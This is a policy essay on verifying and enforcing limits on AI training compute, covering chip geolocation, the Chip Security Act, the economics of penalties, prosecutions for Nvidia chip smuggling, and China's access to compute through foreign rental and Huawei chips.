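A site that draws 55 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 45,000 American homes. Its owner can hardly hide it from the electricity company and would struggle to hide it from satellites. But a site that draws half a megawatt uses less than many hospitals. Satellite and power data can therefore help verify compliance with a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but would do little to verify compliance with the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so the figures in the last column will fall.

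A lower limit also requires a more accurate registry. If a country has 5 million chips as fast as the H100 and loses track of one in 13,000, someone who obtained all the missing chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month.

### Tenants and training runs

Cloud companies know who their customers are and bill them for use, so their records can show who is renting a lot of compute. American rules now depend on such records. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), BIS began in November 2026 to require a licence for overseas data centres that supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms headquartered in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027.

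An H100 scores nearly 16,000 points on the processing measure used in the export rules, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At half their rated speed, these chips would take about fifteen days to perform 10^24 FLOP and five months to perform 10^25. Each cloud company sees only what a customer rents from it, so a regulator would need records from all of them to calculate the customer's total.

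Nvidia has started to collect such information itself. Before it allocates chips to a "neocloud", a smaller company that buys GPUs and rents them out, it reportedly demands a list of the company's customers and how much capacity each one needs. This gives Nvidia information about the market that no government has, but Nvidia is also an interested party because the neoclouds are its customers.

A developer's own report on a training run is the most detailed record and the easiest to falsify, but a regulator can use other people's records to bound how much compute the developer used. Suppose a developer reports a run of 10^25 FLOP and its cloud company billed it for 5 million H100-hours. At half the rated speed, those hours could supply 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The extra compute may have gone to failed experiments or a second run, and the regulator can ask which.

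Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that people will find a way round any single point of control. That is a good reason to compare several records, because a company could then hide a large run only if its landlord, electricity supplier and chip dealer all kept quiet or were mistaken. Comparing records works less well when a government is cheating, since it could order every company in its territory to give the same false figures. Rival countries would therefore need their own inspectors or records from foreign suppliers.

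### Checking where a chip is

The most developed way to check a chip's location remotely is to time a signal. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server within two milliseconds, the signal's round trip is at most 400 kilometres, so the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem nearer, because the signal can't travel any faster. The chip must also be able to prove its identity, so that another chip can't answer in its place.

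IAPS found that such a system would need only new software and would be fairly cheap. It is less precise than GPS but harder to fool. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated it on H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that it would be accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

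CSET researchers compared timing-based geolocation with physical inspections, video inspections, chips that owners send in by post, inventory software, and other kinds of geolocation such as GPS. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing and physical inspection met all four criteria, one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team then simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any of them. Feldgoise still considers inspectors a useful supplement, especially for following up leads.

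On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs. BIS can use the records in audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small share of the market, since OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

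Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date and has not said what happens to companies that decline. Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself. Nvidia supports this only on its two newest generations of chips, which excludes H100s and everything older. A signed report is harder to forge than a spreadsheet, but it still comes from equipment in the owner's hands, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't.

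### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, approved attaching it to the annual defence bill. The act isn't yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The department could choose among several kinds, including signal timing and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic" because owners who know when the auditors are coming can hide things first. Inspections should be random or at very short notice,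 as nuclear inspections can be.

Random visits also make small samples effective. Suppose a company has 100,000 registered chips and has secretly transferred 1 percent of them. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). The same sample works almost as well for a million chips. If only one chip in a thousand is missing, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance. But if the company chooses which 300 to show, or has a week to borrow replacements, the sample is of very little use.

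The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that in private technical discussions Nvidia's staff reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence suggests that some form of tracking is feasible, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia could add signal timing to every exported chip within a year.

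### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Critics worry that attackers could exploit any mechanism in a chip that responds to outsiders. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s and that let the government decrypt protected calls. Officials repeatedly said it was secure, but in 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

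Supporters reply that a timing check does not create a backdoor. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group, maintains that the text "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch, so a manufacturer would still be free to add one. The reply is still a good one for timing checks, because a chip can answer a signal without accepting any commands. It would be much less convincing for the chips Aguirre describes, which stop working unless an authority renews their licence, because anyone who stole the authority's keys could switch off a country's data centres.

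A location accurate to 20 miles reveals little about anyone. CAIS Action Fund also argues that exporters would benefit, since officials who can check where chips go can safely approve more sales. Customer lists are more sensitive, because a neocloud that names its clients to Nvidia shows its most important supplier which of them are growing. An independent auditor with a legal duty of confidentiality could hold the lists instead and tell the regulator only which customers had passed a threshold.

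Inspecting a training run is the most intrusive method. The files of a leading model may be worth billions of dollars, and the methods behind it are trade secrets. An inspector with access to both is a security risk, and an inspector from a rival state would be unacceptable for a military project. Totals are easier to share. The provincial officials in Egypt passed on the prices of eleven goods rather than every guild's paperwork, and an AI regulator could likewise report a company's total FLOP without revealing how the company trained its models.

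### From where chips are to what they compute

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was running cloud services for an American company or was part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

This is only a partial objection to the Chip Security Act, which aims to keep chips out of certain countries. It is more serious for a cap on training, because a chip may be where its owner said it would be and still be used for training that the cap forbids.

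Researchers have several ideas for checking the work itself. In one, a developer saves copies of a model at regular points during training and keeps the data used between them. An inspector later picks random stretches of training between copies and repeats them on trusted machines. If the result differs from the next saved copy by more than small rounding errors, the record is false. Suppose a developer falsified 5 percent of the stretches. An inspector who repeated 60 of them would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false stretch (1 − 0.95^60). In a run of 10,000 stretches, this would take 0.6 percent of the original compute.

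Another idea is to keep the connections between groups of chips so slow that the groups can answer customers' questions separately but can't easily train one large model together. This limit would be simple to inspect, but reinforcement learning would weaken it, as it does other limits on connection speed.

| Method | State in December 2026 | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | In use | That particular chips are present |
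| Satellite and power data | In use for large sites | Rough capacity |
| Signed reports from chips | In use on some new chips | Claimed identity and location |
| Signal timing | Demonstrated, but not compulsory | That a chip is within a certain area |
| Cloud billing records | Exist, but no regulator combines them | How much compute a customer rented |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Design | That a declared run took place as described |
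| Slow links between groups of chips | Design | That one large run would be impractical |
| Chips that need a renewable licence | Design | That use stays within the licensed amount |

The methods in use today mostly establish where chips are, while most methods for establishing what the chips compute exist only as designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that many of the ideal technical solutions don't exist yet, but argues that physical access can often take their place. Inspectors could live at a data centre, watch its network cables and question its staff without any new kind of chip. States would have to be very worried about AI, or about one another, to allow such inspections.

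Inspectors also have to account for every chip's time, because even a perfect check on declared training would miss work the developer didn't declare. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work used 6.5 million, the other 700,000 may have been lost to repairs and idle time, but at half the rated speed they would also have been enough for a secret run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times what the draft treaty allows.

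## Penalties, enforcement and illegal trade

Discovering a forbidden training run may not deter the next one. Deterrence depends on what developers expect to gain from breaking the law, how likely they think punishment is, and how severe it would be.

### When breaking a cap pays

Economists usually treat lawbreaking like any other business decision. A company evades a cap if it would gain more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Stigler (1974) explains in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction is an expected punishment of $100.

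In the worked example, with a cap of 20, a buyer and a seller together gain 40 from each illegal unit. If rising demand doubles that gain to 80, the penalty needed to deter them also doubles.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed when the gain is 40 | Penalty needed when the gain is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | above 800 | above 1,600 |
| 10% | above 400 | above 800 |
| 25% | above 160 | above 320 |
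| 50% | above 80 | above 160 |

These figures assume that offenders who are caught keep the gain and pay the penalty. If officials also confiscate the gain, a penalty of 760 is enough at a 5 percent chance of being caught (0.95 × 40 ÷ 0.05).

If offenders cared only about the average outcome, a government could cut its inspectors and raise its penalties without losing any deterrence. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, shows that the cheapest policy would then be to catch almost no offenders and punish those few very severely. Policemen and judges cost money, while a harsher sentence seems to cost nothing. Becker thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of conviction. Diocletian's Edict fits the same pattern, since it set a death penalty but named no inspectors.

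In practice, harsher penalties are a poor substitute for detecting more offenses. Many judges believe that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, and Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that generally found this. In his model, this response means that offenders like risk, so a 5 percent chance of losing 800 deters them less than a 50 percent chance of losing 80, even though the average loss is the same.

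Some offenders also can't pay the full fine. If a company has only 300 to lose, a 5 percent chance of an 800 fine costs it an average of 15, not 40. And judges or juries may refuse to convict when they think the sentence is too harsh. If a legislator doubles a penalty from 400 to 800, and acquittals then cut the chance of punishment from 10 percent to 4 percent, the expected penalty falls from 40 to 32.

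### One death penalty for every offence

The same arithmetic suggests how the Edict could have frightened away honest sellers while more determined ones kept trading. The honest merchant in the earlier example, who earned 10 denarii a sale, would stay in business only if he valued his life at less than 100,000 denarii.

Suppose another merchant sells wine secretly at home to people he knows and makes 100 denarii on each sale. His customers can't report him without confessing to a capital crime, so his risk may be no higher than the honest merchant's. If the risk of execution is one in 10,000 per sale, the secret trade is worthwhile for anyone who values his life at less than a million denarii. A man who values his at 500,000 would close his market stall and keep selling from home. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the secret seller being about as safe as the honest one.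 But Lactantius describes sellers who were afraid to offer goods openly.

Stigler points out that wrongful convictions also weaken deterrence, because obeying the law then gives less protection. If officials condemn 5 percent of cheats and no honest sellers, the penalty must exceed 800 to deter a seller who would gain 40 by cheating. If they also condemn 4 percent of honest sellers, cheating adds only one percentage point to the risk, and the penalty must exceed 4,000.

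The Edict also imposed the same penalty for every overcharge, so a dealer willing to ask 110 denarii for a modius of wheat capped at 100 risked no heavier punishment by asking 300. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. The problem is less severe if officials pursue large offences harder, as Stigler expects them to, because the chance of punishment then rises with the size of the offence. Roman governors may have done this, but no known record of a trial under the Edict shows how they treated minor offenders.

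A compute cap with a single fine would have the same fault. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the fine is $1 billion for any breach. A developer that has already used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would pay no more if it continued to 10^27. The fine should therefore increase with every FLOP above the limit. Concealment should carry a separate, heavier penalty. A developer can exceed the limit by mistake, because different estimates of chip utilization can change the calculated total by a factor of two, and a developer that finds such an error should be better off reporting it than deleting the records.

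### The illegal trade in AI chips

No government has enforced a cap on compute. The nearest modern test is the American licence requirement for exporting advanced AI chips to China, in force since October 2022. For most of that time, Chinese companies have wanted far more of these chips than they could legally buy.

CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington, estimated that people linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The researchers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, based the 2024 figures on public evidence and a probabilistic model that uses ranges instead of single figures for uncertain inputs.

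The true number could therefore be a fourteenth of the median or more than double it. If prosecutors are right about a single Californian dealer, the bottom of the range now looks too low. CAIS Action Fund values 140,000 smuggled chips at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the dealer's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. At those prices, that would buy 3,500 to 4,900 chips, a third to a half of the lowest worldwide estimate for that year.

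No comparable estimate exists for 2025, but the trade continued. CAIS Action Fund reports that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months of that year.

It is harder to establish how much extra the Chinese buyers paid. Court records provide better evidence of what alleged smugglers paid their suppliers. In a Houston case, The Wire China found that one order for 2,400 chips came to $55.6 million, or about $23,000 a chip. The Californian dealer ordered 27 complete servers for about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. CAIS Action Fund's valuation is a little higher, but the difference could reflect newer or more expensive servers rather than a black-market premium.

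### The prosecutions

The largest case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

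The defendants allegedly used thousands of dummy servers to deceive Super Micro's own auditors. The company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say the real ones had already left for China. An inspection like this can do more harm than good by giving officials false confidence. Dummies would fail a check that required a response to a timed signal or proof of a chip's identity.

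The other cases are smaller. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the Houston case, in which Alan Hao Hsu and his company admitted smuggling. Dallas Express' *Houston Man Pleads Guilty in $160M Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Ring* reports that the authorities seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a Tampa case involving two completed exports and two that officials stopped. The Californian dealer is Greg Lui, whose arrest the Justice Department announced in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

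| Case | Trade alleged or admitted | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it sent to China | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Houston | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Tampa | 400 chips exported, two further shipments stopped | Four people charged in November 2025 |
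| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested in October 2026 |

Punishment has been slow. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that Ting-Wei Sun, the broker in the case, has pleaded guilty to four counts. EconoTimes gives his sentencing date as September 2027, more than two years after the shipments of spring 2025. The co-founder is due in court in May 2027.

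Other governments are prosecuting too. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China.

### Do the penalties deter smugglers?

Public figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a fine must be to deter chip smuggling. Suppose a Chinese buyer pays 50 percent above the legal price, and shipping, false papers and middlemen cost a fifth of the premium. For every $100 of chips, the buyer pays $150 and the smugglers gain $40 after $10 in costs. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, here $200. A fine of that size deters smuggling if the chance of paying it is above 20 percent.

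That chance is very uncertain. The $176 million that Lui's company allegedly received in 2024 is only about 3 percent of the estimated value of all chips smuggled that year. A high figure comes from assuming that half of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China in 2024 and counting all of the Lui and Houston trade in the same year. The total is then $1.7 billion, about a third of the lower estimate of $5 billion. The expected fine on $100 of chips is therefore between about $6 and $68, compared with an assumed gain of $40.

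| Premium over the legal price | Gain on $100 of chips, after costs | Chance of a $200 fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $16 | 8% |
| 50% | $40 | 20% |
| 100% | $80 | 40% |

Even the high figure overstates the risk, because an indictment doesn't always lead to punishment. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says that the smuggling of American technology to China has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. However, prosecutors may still bring more charges for 2024, and defendants also face up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to break the export-control law.

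Prison adds less deterrence than it seems to when the sums are large. A broker who keeps a tenth of a $160 million trade gains $16 million. If he would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison, even a certain ten-year sentence costs him the equivalent of only $10 million, so he comes out ahead unless the court also takes his money. Hsu's company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain, a limit that grows with the offence. But even if a court confiscates the gain and then fines the company twice that amount, smuggling is still profitable on average whenever the chance of punishment is below one in three.

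BIS, the agency that runs the export controls, had a budget of about $191 million in 2024 and a staff of several hundred to cover every kind of controlled product and every country. The budget was about 3 to 4 percent of the estimated value of the chips smuggled that year, and CAIS Action Fund argues that BIS lacks the resources to stop the smuggling.

A larger budget would help only if BIS used it to raise the chance of detection. Stigler complains that agencies justify their spending by counting their activity, as when the Federal Trade Commission reported inspecting 12,625 plants to check the labels on furs and textiles. A compute regulator could likewise list thousands of visits to data centres without knowing how many illegal clusters it had missed. Random audits would give it a better idea, because the violation rate in a random sample can be used to estimate the rate in the whole industry.

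*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes earlier checks. The government would certify chip distributors and require sellers to use approved shipping companies, which would report to BIS. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for buyers headquartered in the United States. Officials can now question many of these orders before the chips leave, which is easier than tracing the chips afterwards.

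### Reselling access to models

A cap on access creates its own illegal trade, with no physical goods for customs officers to inspect. An approved customer can secretly sell the use of their account to someone the developer would refuse.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that cyberattacks by people using AI had risen markedly since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets one program send requests to another, in this case to an AI model. The agency's report establishes that illegal resale exists but gives no figure for its volume.

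Developers can close a reseller's account much faster than a court can sentence a smuggler, but the loss to the reseller may be small. Suppose a new account costs a reseller $100 to set up and earns $50 a day. The reseller loses money only if the developer closes the account in less than two days. If detection takes a month, the reseller has earned $1,500, enough to set up 15 more accounts.

Raising the cost of an account would help more than prosecuting a few resellers. A refundable deposit of $2,000 would turn the same month into a loss, though it would also deter students and small companies. Closing every illegal account would do little against attackers who can manage with an open-weight model.

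### Fines, licences and informants

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act sets duties rather than a cap, and the fines seem large enough to make an established company comply with them. A provider with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. If the duties on a model cost €20 million, complying is cheaper than risking the maximum fine when the chance of receiving it is above about 2 percent.

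The same fine would be far too small to enforce a cap. If a forbidden training run would bring the company a profit of €1.5 billion, it could pay the full €900 million and still gain €600 million. A start-up with no sales could spend €500 million of its investors' money on training and risk a fine of only €15 million. It would make more sense to base the fine on the cost of the forbidden run or the value of the company than on turnover.

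The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market. This could cost a company with many European customers more than the fine, but it would matter little to a developer that kept the model for its own research.

Losing a licence is potentially the most expensive sanction for a large developer. Suppose a company earns €5 billion a year and would gain €1.5 billion from a forbidden training run. A 20 percent chance of losing its licence for two years would cost it €2 billion on average, which is more than the gain. But if hospitals, banks and ministries use the company's models every day, officials may be as reluctant to close it as juries were to hang thieves. A narrower suspension that lets the company serve existing customers but not train new models would be easier to carry out and therefore more credible.

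Fines on a company fall on its shareholders, who may have known nothing about the offence, while personal liability falls on the people who made the decision. If a chief executive and the head of training had to sign each report on compute, neither could later blame a subordinate for miscalculating it. But executives outside the country may be beyond the court's reach, as the missing Super Micro defendant shows.

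Insiders may be the most likely to expose violations, especially when a developer owns its chips and no outside buyer or seller is involved. Suppose 50 people know about an illegal run and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 39 percent (1 − 0.99^50). If a reward raises each person's chance to 3 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 78 percent. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected in export-control cases.

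The reward has to outweigh the informant's other interests. Employees of leading developers often hold shares, so a report that ruins the company may cost them millions, and they may also believe in the project. Rewards can attract false accusations too, which would again put honest people at risk. A regulator could guard against this by paying only after chip, power or cloud records confirm the accusation.

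Offering immunity to the first participant who confesses is cheaper than paying a reward. The Edict did the opposite by threatening both buyers and sellers with death. American prosecutors use a limited version of this. Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if they ask.

None of these sanctions works well if it comes too late. A training run may take a month, but the Super Micro case will take years. A developer might also believe that a new model would make it too rich or powerful for any court to punish, and then even a very large fine would not deter it. For the most dangerous runs, a regulator therefore needs the power to stop work immediately, before guilt is decided, for example by ordering the cloud company to disconnect the chips.

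### What a leaky cap still does

A cap can reduce trade even when cheating is widespread. In the worked market, illegal trade grows until the evasion gap is no larger than the expected penalty. If the expected penalty is 20 a unit, people trade 30 units in total, ten more than the cap allows but ten fewer than they would with no law.

A cap with weak enforcement works like a tax equal to the expected penalty. It also has the weakness of a tax, because the quantity rises with demand unless the government raises the penalty or catches more offenders.

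Supporters of export controls make a similar case for the American rules. CAIS Action Fund argues that the controls still hold China back despite rampant smuggling, and cites the head of DeepSeek, who calls them the biggest barrier to Chinese progress. It puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with an estimated annual Chinese demand of 1.8 million for Nvidia's H20 alone. Smuggling also makes chips more expensive, and at a premium of 50 percent, a fixed budget buys a third fewer. Even if all 140,000 chips in the median estimate for 2024 were H100s, they would amount to about 8 percent of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

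CNAS takes the opposing view that smuggling has significantly undermined the controls. The same 140,000 H100s would have more processing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023. They would also have more than 840,000 H20s would, since an H20 has less than a sixth of an H100's speed. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* predicts that smuggling networks will adapt as enforcement tightens. American policy has also wavered, and people who expect a law to loosen soon have less reason to fear or respect it. In December 2025, the month in which prosecutors announced the Houston case, the government agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, one of the chips that Hsu had admitted smuggling.

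The two sides are partly judging the controls by different standards. If the aim is to keep a rival behind, every chip that officials stop is a gain, and a leak of 8 percent may be tolerable. A much smaller leak could undermine a cap on dangerous training, because 390 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. CNAS came close to this stricter standard in 2023, when it wrote that smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below the needs of a single AI laboratory. Its median estimate of smuggling in 2024 was hundreds of times higher.

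## Suppliers and countries outside the cap

Buyers can get round a cap legally, without smuggling, by using compute from a place or supplier that the cap doesn't cover. Economists call this leakage. A cap that binds in one place raises the price there, which makes it more profitable to supply the same thing from somewhere else.

In the worked market, a cap of 20 units raises the price from 60 to 80. Suppose foreign sellers can supply the good for 65 a unit and the cap doesn't cover their sales. Without the cap they sell nothing, because the home price is only 60. With it, they sell 15 units, which brings the total to 35 and the price down to 65. Those sales replace 75 percent of the 20 home-made units that the cap took off the market. If foreign supply cost 75 a unit, foreign sellers would replace only five units, and at 80 or more they would replace none.

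Leakage can also make a cap look well obeyed. Once buyers can get foreign units at 65, the evasion gap at home falls from 40 to 25, so fewer people have a reason to break the law. Yet total use is only five units lower than with no law.

AI from outside a cap can come from data centres in other countries, chips made outside the controlled supply chain, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the evidence comes from the American export controls, under which China is the capped market and much of the rest of the world is outside the cap.

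### Renting chips abroad

The 2022 export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from using them. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Until November 2026, a data centre in Indonesia could therefore legally rent a Chinese company chips that Nvidia could not ship to China.

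Chinese companies used this freedom on a large scale. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so at half their rated speed these chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, used a Singaporean subsidiary to gain access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through a British cloud company. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the subsidiary provided 73 percent of the British company's revenue in 2025, yet the company never mentioned ByteDance directly in its filings for an American share sale.

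ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
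| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

The largest figure is also the least certain. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known foreign site and then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered sites. A second calculation, based on how much compute China's models need, gave nearly the same total, but with ranges this wide some of the agreement may be luck. Smuggling could also be larger, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000.

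ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of long-distance communication delays. Tan, however, writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia. Tan's account is easier to believe, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre rather than with engineers in Beijing.

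The release of Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model from China, drew attention to this rental market, and in August 2026 American officials began to map it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls remote access a loophole. By November, Chinese companies expected new restrictions and were trying to rent more capacity abroad first, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026).

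### The AI Diffusion Rule

The clearest attempt to cap the number of chips in whole countries was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy without limit. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could expect a refusal. Every other country got an allocation, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives as 790 million points of processing performance. This was equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips, at 15,832 points each.

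| Buyer outside the 18 allies and the embargoed countries | Limit in advanced chips |
|---|---|
| A country, by default | 50,000 |
| A country whose government signed an agreement with the United States | 100,000 |
| A company that met American security standards | 320,000 over two years |
| A single order of up to about 1,700 chips | No licence needed |

The limits come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A country could have received more chips than its limit, because small orders didn't count toward it. The allowances of approved companies didn't count either, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains. A country with one approved company could have received 370,000 chips, over seven times its basic allocation. Even the basic allocation was enough for a training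 run of 10^26 FLOP in just over three weeks, if one developer could use all of it. The rule was designed to keep the very largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, and it would have done little to enforce a low limit on training.

On the day the rule was released, MeriTalk reported that industry executives said it would derail progress in AI. The Trump administration withdrew it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected to the burden on companies and to the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had "downgraded" to a second tier. The objection about relations would apply to any cap that gives some countries a smaller share than others. No country ever reached its allocation, so nobody knows whether the caps would have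 held or how much compute would have leaked past them.

BIS took eighteen months to issue a substitute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 licence rule for data centres with Chinese customers also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. The new rule's threshold of about 760 H100s is 1/66 of the old country allocation, and data centres that share work as one system count together. The rule still applies after chips are sold, so an owner who later starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold may need a licence.

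The new rule does not limit how many chips a country may hold. That makes sense if the danger is Chinese access, but a cap on dangerous training would also have to cover developers from everywhere else. Data centres inside the United States are another gap. Tan notes that a sale to an American company operating at home is not an export, so BIS has few tools to control what that company's customers do with the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access, had passed the House by May 2026.

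### Chips from outside the supply chain

A limit that governments enforce through Nvidia and its suppliers doesn't restrict chips from other manufacturers. The most important of these is Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. The full Epoch AI report projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents of compute, compared with 23 million from Nvidia.

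Huawei's main difficulty is getting high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to the processor, because China still makes very little of it. About a third of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and the stockpile will probably run out this year. Huawei has partly adapted by putting slower memory in half of its 2026 chips and using those chips for the stage of inference that depends least on memory speed. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

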